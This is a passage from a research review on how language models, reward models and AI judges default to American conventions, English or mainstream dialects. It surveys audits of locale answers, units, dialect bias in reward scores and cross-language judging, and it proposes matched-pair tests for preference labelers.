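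The next table combines the study's results for American and Chinese models. Each row covers 420 answers, and the figures are percentages.

| Prompt language | System prompt | United States | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | None added | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| English | Helpful | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
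| English | One answer | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| Chinese | None added | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Chinese | Helpful | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| Chinese | One answer | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

With no added system prompt, 72% of the English answers compared several countries or stayed general, and 24% used American rules. When the models had to give one answer, the American share rose to 74.5%.

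The instruction mostly changed how often models committed to a country, and had much less effect on which country they chose. Models already defaulted to the United States without an added system prompt, but their more cautious answers made this harder to see. Among English answers that settled on a single country, 83% chose the United States with no added system prompt, 95% with the helpful prompt, and 82% when the model had to give one answer.

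This matters for labeling because a judge that must pick A or B also has to commit. But the judge compares two existing answers, and it may rate a British answer highly even if it would not have written that answer itself. The 74.5% therefore does not estimate how often a judge would prefer American answers.

On English prompts, the Chinese models used American rules less often than the American models when they could compare countries or stay general. The rates were 16% and 29% with no added system prompt, and 19% and 30% with the helpful system prompt. But when the models had to give one answer, the Chinese models used American rules in 81% of cases, compared with 70% for the American models. A developer in Europe or Asia therefore can't assume that a labeling model from outside the United States will avoid the American default.

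Chinese prompts mostly drew Chinese rules or general explanations, and American rules never exceeded 2.4% of answers. Wang and Suresh suggest that in training data, English legal terms often occur near the names of American institutions, and Chinese terms near those of mainland China. They also mention human feedback as a possible cause. Their audit can't separate these explanations. Companies may also add hidden instructions to online models.

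Some Chinese prompts may also have contained clues to the country. All of them used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One asked about *xingzheng fuyi* (administrative reconsideration), the name of a specific procedure in mainland Chinese law, so it is reasonable for a model to answer that prompt with Chinese rules.

### Why the two audits seem to disagree

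Mor-Lan and colleagues found American answers in half of all non-English replies, whereas Wang and Suresh found American rules in almost no Chinese ones. Much of this gap comes from scoring. The Korean reply that listed codes for Korea, North America and Japan counts as an American answer in LocQA, but Wang and Suresh would have labeled it "several countries". Erasure, the LocQA category closest to Wang and Suresh's label for American rules, made up 6.5% of replies, which is much nearer to the 1.0% to 2.4% they found.

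The types of question also differ. A telephone code takes only a few characters, so a model can easily add the American one. Describing how to file taxes takes several paragraphs, and to be specific, the model has to choose a country. Legal vocabulary also gives it more clues about which country is meant than a question about stop signs does. Finally, LocQA's average covers 11 languages, including Hebrew and Indonesian. Chinese has an enormous amount of text about one country's institutions, so results for Chinese may not hold for languages with less such text.

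In both audits, models favored the United States when answering English prompts. It was over-represented in LocQA, and it was by far the most common choice in Wang and Suresh's study when a model settled on one country.

### Humans and AI judges as auditors

Wang and Suresh labeled all their answers by hand because they worried that an AI judge would share the assumptions under study. For example, a judge that treats American tax rules as the default might label an answer based on them as general rather than American. They took this precaution without testing any AI judge.

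Mor-Lan and colleagues used an AI judge, but its task was easier because it was given the known answers and only had to find them in the reply. The researchers checked 80 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 92%. They also repeated the evaluation with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and the two judges' global scores for the models correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.99). An error peculiar to one judge is therefore unlikely, though both could make the same mistakes. The correlation was weaker for framing (r = 0.85), which requires more interpretation than matching an answer.

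For *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 English information requests from real conversations with chatbots. Replies to these requests are harder to judge because there is no answer key. An AI judge marked a reply as a failure if the query gave no sign of a country and the reply presented American institutions, laws or dollar amounts as if they applied everywhere. A reply passed if it clearly warned that the information was American. The table gives the percentage of replies that failed. A single source could answer a factual question, while an analytical question calls for advice or comparison.

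| Model | Factual, no web search | Analytical, no web search | Factual, with search | Analytical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2 | 13.4 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6 | 9.5 | 21.0 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0 | 10.2 | not tested | not tested |

These rates are lower than those in the other audits partly because they cover all kinds of queries, including ones like "Foods high in protein," where a reply can hardly fail. The failure rate must be higher among questions whose answers depend on the country, but the study does not report it. With web search, failures became less common for Gemini but roughly doubled for Claude, perhaps because searches in English return many American pages.

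The human coders found this criterion harder than any other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.28 before discussion and only 0.40 afterward. For sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, it was 1.00. Two of the study's examples of American bias show why coders had trouble with this criterion. One reply to a question about whether government agencies hire trainee property appraisers named the IRS and other American agencies, which is a clear case of assuming a country. Another reply, to a question about the easiest way to make money, suggested Craigslist and DoorDash, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that assumes a country.

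The AI judge matched the final human labels in 83% of 31 test cases. Its 17% error rate is larger than nearly all the failure rates in the table, so small differences between models mean little. The low human agreement is also a problem for preference data, because if trained coders looking for American assumptions can't agree on what counts as one, ordinary labelers are unlikely to penalize them consistently.

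### Units and prices

Units are an exception to the general US default. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) showed models pictures of thermometers, rooms, vehicles and goods for sale, and asked for a temperature, distance, speed, size or price. They used images so that the question would not suggest a unit. When asked separately where the user came from, with no clues, the models often declined to guess, but they named the United States more than any other country. Qwen3-VL-32B named it 94% of the time. Yet the same models mostly gave measurements in metric units, which few Americans use for these purposes. They did use US currency, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite giving every price in dollars and the other models giving similar results.

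Models may default to dollars because web text mentions them so often. In a large collection of web text, Miao and colleagues found 113 million occurrences of "USD", about twice as many as for all the other currencies in their study combined. Frequency explains the choice of units less well. Metric units made up about 60% of mentions for distance and temperature and about half for room sizes, but about 30% for speed.

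The researchers then added hints about the user's country to the conversation, such as the name of a French shop. With two hints, the models could almost always name the country when asked, but they still often gave the wrong unit. Instructions to work out the user's background before answering largely closed the gap in the bigger models. A labeler could likewise recognize that a user is French but not mark down an answer in Fahrenheit.

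The units in a model's answer can also depend on the place the question is about. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models for figures about particular places without specifying a unit. The models gave every distance in kilometers for cities in Germany, Russia, China and Japan, but 73% of distances in miles for American cities. They always gave food prices per pound for the United States and per kilogram for the other 76 countries. But they gave countries' economic output per person in US dollars 80% of the time and in the local currency 17% of the time. Economists normally report this figure in dollars, so it isn't clear that the models were assuming an American reader.

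Accuracy usually fell when Bui and colleagues asked models for a different unit. On a scale where 100 means no error, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on food prices per kilogram and 29 when it had to convert the same prices to pounds. This could affect preference labels even if the labeler has no preferred unit, because a labeler that rewards accuracy would tend to pick answers in the unit the model handles best. For money, that is usually the dollar.

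### Dates, code and answer keys

No published audit appears to have measured which date order models assume for 04/05, which hemisphere's seasons they assume, or which country's formats they use in the code they write. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, tested whether five models could convert dates, times and numbers to another country's format when asked, and found that including the rules in the prompt helped. A date test in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts every valid reading of an ambiguous date, so it doesn't measure which reading models favor.

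Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, examined spelling, dates, times and units in 11 widely used tests of language models. Depending on the test, 62% to 94% of the country-specific conventions they found were American. With spelling left out, American conventions were still the majority in eight of the 11 tests. The exceptions were two tests with many science questions and one on medicine.

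They then took correct answers to DROP, a reading test, and rewrote them with another valid spelling, date format or time format. DROP's exact-match rule gives credit only if an answer has the same wording as the answer key, apart from minor details. Under this rule, the score fell from 100% to 33%. The sample was small, so the true drop could be from 36 to 92 percentage points. Under a more lenient rule that gives partial credit for shared words, the score still fell to 77%.

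Exact match is not an AI labeler, and a language model grading the same answers might accept all of them. But developers can also use exact match to reward answers during training, and a model trained this way would learn the answer key's date format even if nobody involved preferred it.

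## Reward model scores for matched texts in different kinds of English

Audits of what models write cannot show how a labeler would choose between an American answer and an equally good British one. A direct test would keep the prompt and the content of the answer fixed, change only the locale markers, and compare the scores. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used this design to measure how a reward model responds to features such as bold text and lists. Their two measures would work for locale too:

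mean score gap = average of [r(prompt, American version) − r(prompt, British version)]

win rate = (American wins + ½ × ties) / number of pairs

The mean score gap and the win rate can give different results. Suppose the American version scores 0.1 higher in 90 of 100 pairs and 0.9 lower in the other ten. The mean gap is zero, but the American win rate is 90%, and a developer who turned these scores into preference labels would get 90 American winners. A test of a reward model should therefore report both measures. AI judges that only pick a winner produce no scores, so a test of them can report only the win rate.

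No published study appears to have compared reward model scores for matched texts that differ in spelling, units, currency or institutions. The closest test is Chari and colleagues' spelling swap, but it used models that rank search results. For reward models, the closest evidence comes from experiments on American dialects.

### Changing only the locale markers

If a test swapped every marker at once, nobody could tell which one moved the score. Each kind of marker needs its own pairs, for example:

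| Marker | American version | British version |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Choose a neutral color for the hall | Choose a neutral colour for the hall |
| Units | Keep the room at 68 °F | Keep the room at 20 °C |
| Dates | The party is on Saturday, June 5 | The party is on Saturday 5 June |
| Currency | Sample invoice: gardening, $200 | Sample invoice: gardening, £200 |
| Institutions | File with the IRS by April 15 | File with HMRC by 31 January |

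Spelling is the easiest to test, because a short program could apply Nayeem and Rafiei's word list without touching anything else in the answer.

Units need exact conversion, which can make one version sound odd. An oven temperature of 350 °F is 176.7 °C, which no British recipe would use, and rounding it to 180 °C slightly changes the content. Room temperature avoids the problem because 68 °F is exactly 20 °C. The British version also shouldn't use metric units throughout. Miao and colleagues counted Celsius as correct for British temperatures but miles per hour for speeds, and they left British distances and room sizes out of their test because usage is mixed. It would therefore be reasonable to mark down a British driving answer for using kilometers per hour.

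Invented amounts work better than real prices when matched texts use different currencies. A sample invoice can list $200 in one version and £200 in the other without any conversion, whereas an American price converted to pounds may not match what anything costs in Britain. An Australian version would be harder to write because Australians also use the dollar sign.

Texts about institutions are the hardest to match because the two versions contain different facts. Testers can match their length and number of details, but a labeler may still favor the American answer because it can check facts about the IRS more reliably than facts about HMRC, the British tax agency. Testers can separate this lack of knowledge from an American default by repeating the test with prompts that name Britain. If the British answer wins those comparisons but loses when the prompt names no country, the cause is the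 default.

Labelers also have biases unrelated to locale. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes much of this problem, since a judge that always picked the first answer would average exactly 50% for each answer. The judges also chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that length still affected scores in five high-quality reward models too, as did the writing styles of particular language models.

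That last bias matters if a language model writes the British versions, because the reward model may respond to the rewriter's style. Wang and colleagues used rewriters from three companies and checked whether the results agreed. *RATE* (2024) offers another control, rewriting twice. A tester would turn an American answer into a British one, turn that back into an American one, and compare the scores of the two rewritten versions. Both have been rewritten, so the effects of the rewriter's style should largely cancel.

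The choice of prompts can also change the result. Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, and found almost no bonus for lists (0.02) on a broad mixture of prompts, but a bonus of 2.30 on how-to questions about everyday tasks. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 2.30 corresponds to a 91% preference for the list. Recipes and repairs are also where units of measurement come up most, so a locale test on general prompts could miss a strong preference.

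The test does not need to be very large either. If a judge's true American win rate were 62%, about 130 independent pairs would be enough to detect the preference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate were 55%, the same chance of detection would require nearly 800 pairs.

### Mainstream and African American English

*Rejected Dialects* is the most detailed study of how reward models score different kinds of English. It compares White Mainstream English, its term for what others call standard American English, with African American Language (AAL), which many linguists call African American Vernacular English. The study tested 17 reward models on two sets of paired texts.

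The larger part of the study used RewardBench, the public test set of chosen and rejected answers. After removing coding examples, the researchers had 1,843 prompts, each with two answers. They translated all these texts into AAL with ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. AAL speakers had checked the rules in earlier work and rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

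The other set had 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets in AAL that people had rewritten in mainstream English. These pairs had no prompts, so the researchers left the prompt empty.

The first test measured accuracy, or how often a reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. All 17 models were less accurate when the prompt and both answers were in African American Language (AAL). Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, with drops ranging from 1 to 7 points, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant. One model preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred an answer that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

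Both answers in each comparison were in the same dialect, so this loss is different from a preference for mainstream English. It suggests a separate risk for locale, that a labeler with no preference between American and British answers could still be worse at telling good British answers from bad ones. Its labels for British users would then be less reliable.

The reward models' preference between dialects depended heavily on which texts the researchers used. They measured it with Cohen's d, the average difference relative to the spread of the data, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On the rule-translated texts, every model scored mainstream English higher, with d between 0.44 and 1.03. On the human-written pairs, six models significantly favored mainstream English, nine significantly favored African American Language (AAL), and two showed no clear preference.

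The unnatural translations probably explain part of this difference, and the direction of translation may matter as well. The RewardBench pairs began as mainstream English and were translated into AAL, whereas most of the human-written pairs began as AAL. A reward model that scored originals higher than rewrites, whatever the dialect, would favor mainstream English in the first set and AAL in the second. The human-written pairs were also tweets without prompts, unlike the texts reward models normally score, so neither set isolates the effect of dialect. A locale test could avoid the problem of translation direction by starting with American originals for half of its pairs and British originals for the other half.

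*Steering* is the part of the study most like a locale test, because it compared two answers to the same prompt. When the prompt was in mainstream English, all 17 models preferred a mainstream answer to an AAL one, with an average d of 0.62. When the prompt was in AAL, they still preferred the mainstream answer, and the average fell only to 0.57. The user's dialect therefore made little difference to their preference. The answers came from the same translation rules and may sound unnatural, so the size of the preference is uncertain, but this can't easily explain why the models adapted so little to the prompt. By contrast, most of Chari and colleagues' search models favored the spelling used in the query.

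AI judges often see both answers at once, which could strengthen a dialect preference. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and articulateness. The models rated standard American English more favorably on nearly every trait even when they saw one tweet at a time. The differences mostly grew when the models saw the two tweets side by side, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect was 52% larger. Some additional Llama models showed no consistent increase.

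These ratings measured how polite tweets seemed, which is very different from the quality of an answer, and they were not preference labels. But they suggest that grading American and British answers separately could underestimate how strongly a judge prefers one over the other when comparing them directly.

### One answer, two versions of the prompt

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, varied the prompt instead of the answer. The experiment used 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in standard American English and in AAL, and ten reward models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Elle attached the same correct answer to both versions of a problem and calculated:

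gap = r(standard prompt, answer) − r(AAL prompt, answer)

If the scores depended only on meaning, the average gap would be zero. It differed significantly from zero in eight of the ten models, but five of those gave higher scores with the standard prompt and three with the AAL prompt. The direction also varied by task, with an average gap across all models of +0.43 for programming problems, +0.04 for math, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. The math result was not significant, and all the effects were small, with d no larger than 0.25 in either direction. The models use very different score ranges, so these averages mostly reflect the models with the widest ranges.

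Elle also scored single tokens that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", or only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Each token was the whole answer to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" The dialect tokens scored 0.55 points higher on average (d = 0.27). This is evidence against the simple explanation that reward models deduct points for every nonstandard word.

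However, this is weak evidence that the reward models favor dialect, because the two lists don't match in meaning. "Calculate" is a poor answer to that question in any dialect, and a list drawn from math problems probably contains many words like it. Tokens from Singaporean English texts scored clearly higher than standard American ones (d = 0.40), while those from Indian English texts scored barely higher (d = 0.03). Both kinds of text were generated from American originals by a set of rules, so little can be inferred from these figures about how people in Singapore or India write.

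### Why an effect of the prompt can cancel

The experiment with fixed answers has a further limitation, because a preference label compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model's score consists of s(x, y), which depends on the prompt x and the answer y, and an offset c(x), which depends only on the prompt:

r(x, y) = s(x, y) + c(x)

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is then:

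P(A preferred to B) = σ([s(x, A) + c(x)] − [s(x, B) + c(x)]) = σ(s(x, A) − s(x, B))

A reward model could take 10 points off every answer to an AAL prompt and still choose the same winners, because both answers in each pair would lose the same amount. Training on pairs doesn't discourage such an offset either, because the offset doesn't change the probability of the recorded choices.

The next table, with invented scores, shows why testing one answer isn't enough.

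| Prompt | Score of answer A | Score of answer B | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| AAL, first reward model | 1.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| AAL, second reward model | 1.5 | 1.2 | 57% |

Both reward models score answer A at 2.0 with the standard prompt and 1.5 with the AAL prompt, so an experiment that scored only answer A would report the same gap of 0.5 for each. Scoring answer B as well shows that the first model's preference doesn't change, while the second model's preference for A becomes much weaker.

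The same cancellation can occur when developers train an assistant on the scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of this training:

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π is the probability that the assistant gives answer y to prompt x, β sets how strongly the scores change the assistant, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) to every score multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(β c(x)), so the probabilities stay the same.

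An offset can still do harm if developers compare scores across prompts. For instance, if they keep only the examples that score above a fixed threshold, a lower score for every answer to a British prompt would remove British examples from the training data. The gaps in *The Dialect Tax* could matter in that situation, but they don't show which answer a reward model would pick, and the study's design can't separate an offset from a change in preference.

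The accuracy and steering tests in *Rejected Dialects* avoid this problem because they compare two answers to one prompt. A locale test that changes only the answer avoids it too. To test whether a British spelling in the prompt also matters, researchers can score the American and British answers under both versions of the prompt and compare the score difference between the answers in each case.

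### Preferences inherited from the starting model

A preference that dialect experiments find in a finished reward model may have existed before the model was trained on preference labels. Christian and colleagues tested whether a reward model keeps the leanings of the language model it starts from. They asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to rank words about relationships higher, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Meta's Llama favored words about achievement, such as "success" and "skills". The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

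The ten reward models differed in other ways too, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from one Llama and one Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the beginning, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, it took about 100,000 to largely remove the gap. But a third reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. So did two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs with a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

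This persistence makes sense given how reward models are trained. A reward model starts with the original model's internal representation of a text, and the labels adjust how that representation becomes a score. The labels directly affect only how the model scores features that differ between the two answers in a pair. Pairs with one American and one British answer could correct an American leaning, but 100,000 ordinary pairs might contain few of them.

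Nayeem and Rafiei found British spellings less probable than American ones in all ten models they tested, which also suggests that the leaning already exists in base models. Switching to another company's base model might not help if every option leans the same way. Christian and colleagues' method would not detect a shared leaning, because they looked for differences between base models.

Still, a less probable text doesn't always get a lower score. In *The Dialect Tax*, all nine base models assigned lower probability to AAL than to standard English, yet the reward models did not consistently favor standard English. Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on the base version of a Llama model gave higher scores with standard prompts (+0.41), while the one built on the instruction-tuned version gave higher scores with AAL prompts (−0.19). Prompt offsets could account for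 some of this, but Elle's results suggest that word probabilities alone are not a reliable way to predict a reward model's preferences.

### Stigmatized dialects and national standards

Even strong evidence that reward models penalize AAL would not show that they penalize British or Australian English. Many people wrongly regard AAL as broken or offensive English, and labelers may carry that prejudice into their choices. British and Australian English have their own dictionaries and style guides, and are used by governments, universities and newspapers. A reward model that had learned to associate formal writing with quality could penalize AAL but not spellings such as "colour". It might even favor British English, which many people associate with sophistication.

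Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found that prestige can reverse the direction of a bias. They took 260 AAL tweets with standard American equivalents from an existing dataset and added versions in Nigerian Pidgin and in Nigerian Standard English, the formal variety that Nigerian institutions use. They measured the probability that ten open models assigned to various positive and negative adjectives as descriptions of the speaker. All ten models associated AAL and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did standard American English. But they treated Nigerian Standard English more favorably than standard American English when the prompt was about screening tenants, and less favorably when it was about choosing a roommate.

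Nigerian Standard English came out ahead in at least one setting, so nonstandard and foreign varieties of English do not all receive the same penalty. The evidence is limited because a language model wrote the Nigerian versions and the test measured attitudes toward speakers rather than the quality of answers. Even so, it suggests that British English may have an advantage in formal writing, perhaps alongside an American advantage in casual writing.

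Written AAL can differ from mainstream English in grammar throughout a sentence, while a British answer may differ from an American one in a single letter, or not at all. A preference based on spelling alone could therefore be much smaller than the effects in *Rejected Dialects*. The effect could be larger when units or institutions differ, because a labeler that assumes an American user could score a British deadline, temperature scale or tax agency as wrong. None of the dialect experiments changed details like these.

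## AI judges comparing English with other languages

Researchers have tested AI labelers much more directly on translated answers than on American and British ones. Translation changes far more than spelling, and none of the translation experiments tests which country a labeler assumes. But labelers in these experiments judge matched answers, and a labeler may favor the dominant kind of text in one test and not in another.

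The experiments use two designs. In direct comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question in different languages and picks one, which shows which language it picks more often. In separate scoring, the judge grades the same question and answer once in each language, and researchers compare the scores to see whether a 4 means the same thing in Hindi as in English.

### English answers against translated ones

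Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used direct comparison with seven judges: GPT-5.1, two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.3 70B, the multilingual Aya Expanse 32B, and two models built for judging, Prometheus 2 and the multilingual M-Prometheus. They used 11,478 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, which professional translators had put into 14 languages besides English. The judge chose between the correct option and one wrong option, with instructions to ignore the language of the answers. In half of the mixed-language tests the correct option was in English, and in the other half it was in the other language. The researchers then calculated:

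English preference = (accuracy when the correct answer is in English) − (accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language)

Suppose a judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when that answer is in English and 70% of the time when it is in French. Its English preference is the difference, 20 points. If English is correct in half the cases, the judge chooses English 60% of the time overall, from 90% of the cases where English is correct and 30% of the cases where French is. A less knowledgeable judge with 65% accuracy in both languages would have a preference of zero, so the measure separates a preference for English from a lack of knowledge.

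The judges mostly favored English answers when the question was in English, but their preferences differed when it was in the other language. Aya Expanse still favored English almost every time, M-Prometheus almost always favored the answer in the language of the question, and Prometheus 2's preference varied by language.

The results for English questions are hard to interpret because people who ask in English usually want an answer in English. A judge could have learned to prefer English answers to these questions for that reason, and kept doing so despite the instruction. Non-English questions are a better test, and for those the study found evidence of a preference for English in only some of the judges.

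*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) let judges declare a tie and found no general preference for English. The test used 419 pairs in which one answer clearly follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated each pair into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. The judges also compared the better English answer with its Chinese translation, where the right verdict is a tie. The table gives percentages, and the accuracy figures count a tie as half correct.

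| Judge | Accuracy on English pairs | Accuracy on Chinese pairs | English beats its translation | Chinese translation wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 95.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 2.6 | 15.0 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 83.7 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5 | 87.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 97.5 |

All four judges were more accurate in English, but when they did not call a tie, they chose the Chinese version more often. Yin does not specify the language of the instruction in these comparisons, so the judges may have chosen some of the Chinese versions because they matched the instruction's language.

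The judges were also inconsistent, changing 11% to 14% of their verdicts when a pair of answers was translated from English to Chinese. Swapping the order of two English answers changed 12% on average, so translation affected the verdicts about as much as answer order did. Fu and Liu, in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, likewise found poor agreement across 25 languages, at about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

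The option to declare a tie may explain part of the difference between the two studies. A judge with a slight leaning can call a tie when allowed, but when it must pick a winner, as many labeling prompts require, it may break every tie the same way. A test of American and British answers should therefore include a version that doesn't allow ties.

In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) used a reward model trained on preference labels that were all in English to score answers in seven European languages, including English. For answers from their larger model, the languages' average scores differed by at most about 0.9 points, compared with a typical spread of 6 points within a language. When they built preference pairs for training from all seven languages together, English appeared at similar rates among the chosen and rejected answers. Labels from a single language therefore don't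 necessarily create a bonus for that language. But the answers were not translations of one another, so differences in quality could have hidden a preference.

### Whether predictable text explains the preference

AI judges might prefer English answers simply because English text is more predictable to them. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested this using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. They first rewrote the answers in each judge's usual phrasing, so that an unfamiliar style would not count as unexpected content. The judges tended to prefer more predictable answers, but the correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring those figures suggests that perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

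The researchers then compared two formulas for predicting a judge's preference:

preference = a + b × (difference in log perplexity)

preference = a + b × (difference in log perplexity) + (an amount for each language pair)

The extra term improved the predictions, so predictability does not explain everything. The improvement was largest for languages with little online text, such as Yoruba, and much smaller for Chinese.

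This is good evidence that predictability is not the full explanation, but weaker evidence that the judges prefer English itself. The researchers acknowledge that errors in their perplexity measure could make the language term look more important than it is. The term could also reflect poor comprehension, since the judges' accuracy in Yoruba was among their lowest. Like Elle's dialect experiment, the result suggests that the lower probability of British spellings is only a weak reason to expect lower scores.

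### Higher scores outside English

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models scored English answers lower than answers in most other languages. Four AI judges and four reward models were given matched instructions and answers in 23 languages, and each language was scored separately. The judges' average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, ranged from 3.20 for Italian to 3.71 for Hindi, with English near the bottom at 3.25. The reward models gave English their lowest average. Among these models, languages with less text on the web tended to score higher (a rank correlation of −0.81). Two further judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, also placed English among their three lowest-scoring languages.

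These labelers may be overlooking mistakes in other languages rather than showing a bias against English. The researchers scored only the worse answer from each pair, and a labeler that misses mistakes in Hindi will score a bad Hindi answer too high. The standard deviation of the reward models' scores fits this explanation. It was largest in English, at 5.9, and smallest in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, at about 4.7, as it would be if the models distinguished good answers from bad most sharply in English. Scoring the better answers too would help show which explanation is right, because a general bonus for Hindi would raise both scores in a pair, whereas poor comprehension would probably raise the bad answer's score and lower the good one's.

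The quality of the translations is also uncertain. Zhou, Resck and colleagues say that professional human translators produced them, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, describe the same dataset as machine-translated.

Predictability also related to scores differently in this study. Languages whose texts were less predictable received higher scores, although the researchers added up the unexpectedness of every token, whereas perplexity averages it. Within a single language, less predictable answers scored higher in some tasks and lower in others. As in *Fairness or Fluency?*, language still helped predict the scores after the researchers accounted for predictability.

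### One threshold, two acceptance rates

Developers usually check a labeler by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. If a labeler adds the same bonus to every answer in a language, the bonus cancels out when both answers in a pair are in that language, like the prompt offsets in the dialect experiments. In the following example, with invented scores, a reward model gives every Hindi answer 2 points more than its English equivalent, and the developer keeps answers that score above 2.5.

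| Question | Better answer, English | Worse answer, English | Better answer, Hindi | Worse answer, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 |

The better answer scores higher in every pair, so pairwise accuracy is 100% in both languages. But only two of the six English answers pass the threshold, compared with four of the six Hindi ones. One of those four is the worse answer in its pair, and its English version fails the threshold.

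Zhou, Resck and colleagues found gaps of this size in practice. On safety questions, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA had a pairwise accuracy of 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed the same threshold. One question was why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse answer accepted that premise. It failed in English with a score of −4.51, but its Ukrainian translation passed with +3.57.

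A difference in how strictly an AI judge scores two languages could change the contents of a preference dataset. The LLM-jp-4 developers, for example, applied the same minimum score to Japanese and English prompts. If their judge graded one language more strictly, that rule would have removed more pairs in that language, even if the judge ranked the answers perfectly in both.

Subtracting each language's average bonus reduced the average gap in acceptance rates from 33 to 12 percentage points. But the correction depends on identifying the language, and an off-the-shelf tool misidentified 44% of mixed English-Hindi prompts as English. The English threshold accepted 75% of these misidentified cases instead of the intended 50%. A similar correction for British and American users would be harder because a prompt that names no country may contain nothing that identifies the user's locale.

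### Three reasons an English answer may win

A judge may pick an English answer because it reads English better, because the English answer is better, or because it favors English as such.

When both answers in a pair are in the same language, a judge's accuracy measures how well it reads that language. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gaps were smaller in math and engineering than in psychology, business and economics. Some strong judges have almost no gap. In *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges on answers about images in 25 languages, GPT-5 was 81.7% accurate in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. A judge that reads English better doesn't necessarily prefer English answers. If it can't assess a Swahili answer, it may still recognize that the English one is wrong and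 reject it.

An English answer may really be better if the translation is stiff or loses part of the meaning. Most of these experiments began with English originals, so they have the same problem with translation direction as the dialect tests. Bilingual people could check whether both versions are equally good. Doğruöz and colleagues (2026) warn that studies of AI judges in low-resource languages often lack adequate human validation.

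A test for a preference for English itself would need equally good answers, a judge that understands both, and a question in another language. Aya Expanse's choices suggest such a preference, but its test did not fully meet the first two conditions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues came closer with reward models by keeping the prompt in one language and scoring the same answer translated into ten languages. Two reward models leaned toward English, while the strongest was fairly consistent across languages when the prompt was in Chinese. Only some AI labelers, then, seem to prefer English.

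### Preferring English and preferring American content

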